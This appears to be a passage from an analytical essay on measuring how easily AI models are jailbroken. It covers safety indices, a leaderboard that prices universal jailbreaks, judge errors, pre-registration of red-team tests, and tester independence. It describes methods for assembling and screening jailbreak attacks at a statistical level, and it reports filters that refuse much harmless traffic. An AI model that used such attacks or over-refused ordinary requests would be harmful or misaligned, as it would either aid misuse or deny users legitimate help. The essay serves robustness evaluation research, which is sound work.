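A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. The filters in Anthropic's bounty would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, therefore includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common attack techniques. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests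 and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

Readers need both components of the index, the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, to recover an attack success rate. Suppose the first counts twice as much as the second. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80, and so does one that refuses 75% and answers 90%. The first model fails on 10% of harmful requests and the second on 25%. The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety filters. Testing without filters is realistic for an attacker who downloads a model, but it may overstate the risk from a company that hosts the same model with filters.

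### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard counts failed attempts as a cost. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an expert assembled the other 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per type of harm. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 different requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for any one of five types of harm. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the expert's attacks was universal for those two models either.

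The headline prices, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are the total cost of the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the same method to get $24 for cyberattacks on Grok. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were variations on the same idea. A second calculation that accounts for this and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable gives $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round of tests would pay $954.

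The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, of Britain's AISI, reports that testers needed five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content.

For the two models that withstood the attacks, FAR.AI gives a minimum price of about $14,000. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, so an attacker would need more than 330 attempts on average. This minimum is the same for both models and every type of harm, and for biological attacks on Grok and Gemini, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model's safeguards.

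The automated judge probably made the test too strict. After a second round of human review, it had missed 58 of 246 real successes (23.6%) and wrongly accepted 8 of 354 failures (2.3%). Using the earlier formula for judge errors, an attack whose measured rate averages 75% has a true rate of

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 98%.

Some attacks that really worked on 80 or 90% of requests may therefore not have been counted. The judge's miss rate on the best-defended models is unknown, because the 200 responses checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes. But the gap between the models is large, and it widened when the expert chose the attacks, with 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

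Fixed attacks also go out of date. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's answers because they are expensive to run, although it says they can work especially well on the most robust models. It also responsibly sent developers an unredacted report before publication, but their next models may resist the attacks in it without resisting new ones. Similarly, when researchers replayed the queries from Anthropic's bounty against improved filters, the success rate fell further, but nobody had designed those queries to beat the new filters.

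### Registering a test before running it

A tester who logs every attempt can still abandon the whole test if the results are disappointing. Turner and colleagues could identify unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies had to register them with the FDA. Nothing comparable seems to exist for attacks on AI models. The closest scheme may be *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering an AI evaluation in advance and explaining any departures from the plan in a final report. One of its worked examples is a red-team test to find prompts that make GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, produce false statements. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* similarly proposes that, before they begin, testers settle the exact system, the permitted methods and the evidence to keep.

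A registered plan could set the goals, the judge, the number of attempts and the stopping point in advance. It wouldn't need to list the prompts, since a good red team changes those as it learns. For Anthropic's bounty, such a plan could have specified whether a success caused by a mistake in the deployed system would count.

Registration also shows how many results are missing. Suppose 40 teams register the same test and 25 publish, with an average success rate of 30%. The average for all 40 must lie between 19% (if the other 15 teams never succeeded) and 56% (if they always did).

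Attack tests are harder to police than drug trials because a trial run takes so little effort. A company can hardly run a large drug trial in secret, but an attacker can try 20 methods in an afternoon and then register a test of the best one, so the other 19 would still be missing from the record.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises further problems: some work would stay private, a recorded failure is poor evidence against a method if the team was incompetent, and leaving dangerous projects out could create conspicuous gaps that point a novice towards them. For the most sensitive tests, a register could publish only their total number, which would be enough to calculate a worst-case range.

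### Testers who depend on developers

Gray Swan works for some of the companies it ranks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for an October 2026 contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests whose participants sign confidentiality agreements, so its public record may not include everything it knows. Artificial Analysis developed the risk categories behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make AI models.

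No evidence has emerged that these ties changed a result. A complete log makes it hard to hide failures, but a tester who wants to please a developer can still choose weak attacks or a strict judge.

Rules on independence address some of this. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators working inside AI companies keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and had carried out no paid evaluations.

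Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's formal standard for evaluators has serious gaps. He says it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't address an evaluator's worry that a harsh report will end access to future models. That worry may be the hardest problem, because disclosing payments doesn't show readers how much the hope of being invited back affected a report.

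### Retesting a random sample of claims

Complete tests can also help an analyst interpret the public claims that already exist. Suppose people have posted 1,000 different jailbreaks for one model. A tester draws 50 at random and tries them all on the same version of the model, with the same judge and the same number of attempts. Twenty work, so the confirmed share is 40%. For a sample of this size, the *Wilson interval* is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors. Its limits are

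( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with p = 0.4, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 28 to 54%, so between 280 and 540 of the 1,000 claims would probably pass the same test. The interval is valid however selectively people posted, because the tester chose the sample at random. It wouldn't be valid for the 50 most popular posts.

The share of posted jailbreaks that a tester confirms depends on how many times the tester tries each one. If every jailbreak works 5% of the time, ten attempts at each will confirm about 40% of them. Ten attempts would also confirm 40% if that share of the jailbreaks always worked and the rest never did. The tester should therefore record the number of successes for each jailbreak rather than only whether it ever worked.

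Some posters also keep their prompts secret, so their claims can't be tested. If the tester had drawn 60 claims, confirmed 20 and been unable to test ten, the share that would be confirmed if all 60 could be tested would lie between 33% (20/60) and 50% (30/60), before allowing for chance.

If posts include failures, an analyst can also use a complete test by similar attackers on the same goals to estimate r, the ratio by which the odds of success in the posts must be divided to correct them. The estimate is the odds of success in the posts divided by the odds in the test. But reruns of successful attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contest suggest that r may differ between models.

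The 50 retests alone can't show how many attempts went unposted. If 400 of the 1,000 claims are real and each counts as one success, the success rate would be 4% with 10,000 attempts and 0.004% with ten million. The retests would give the same result either way. Successes that attackers kept private would raise either rate by an unknown amount.
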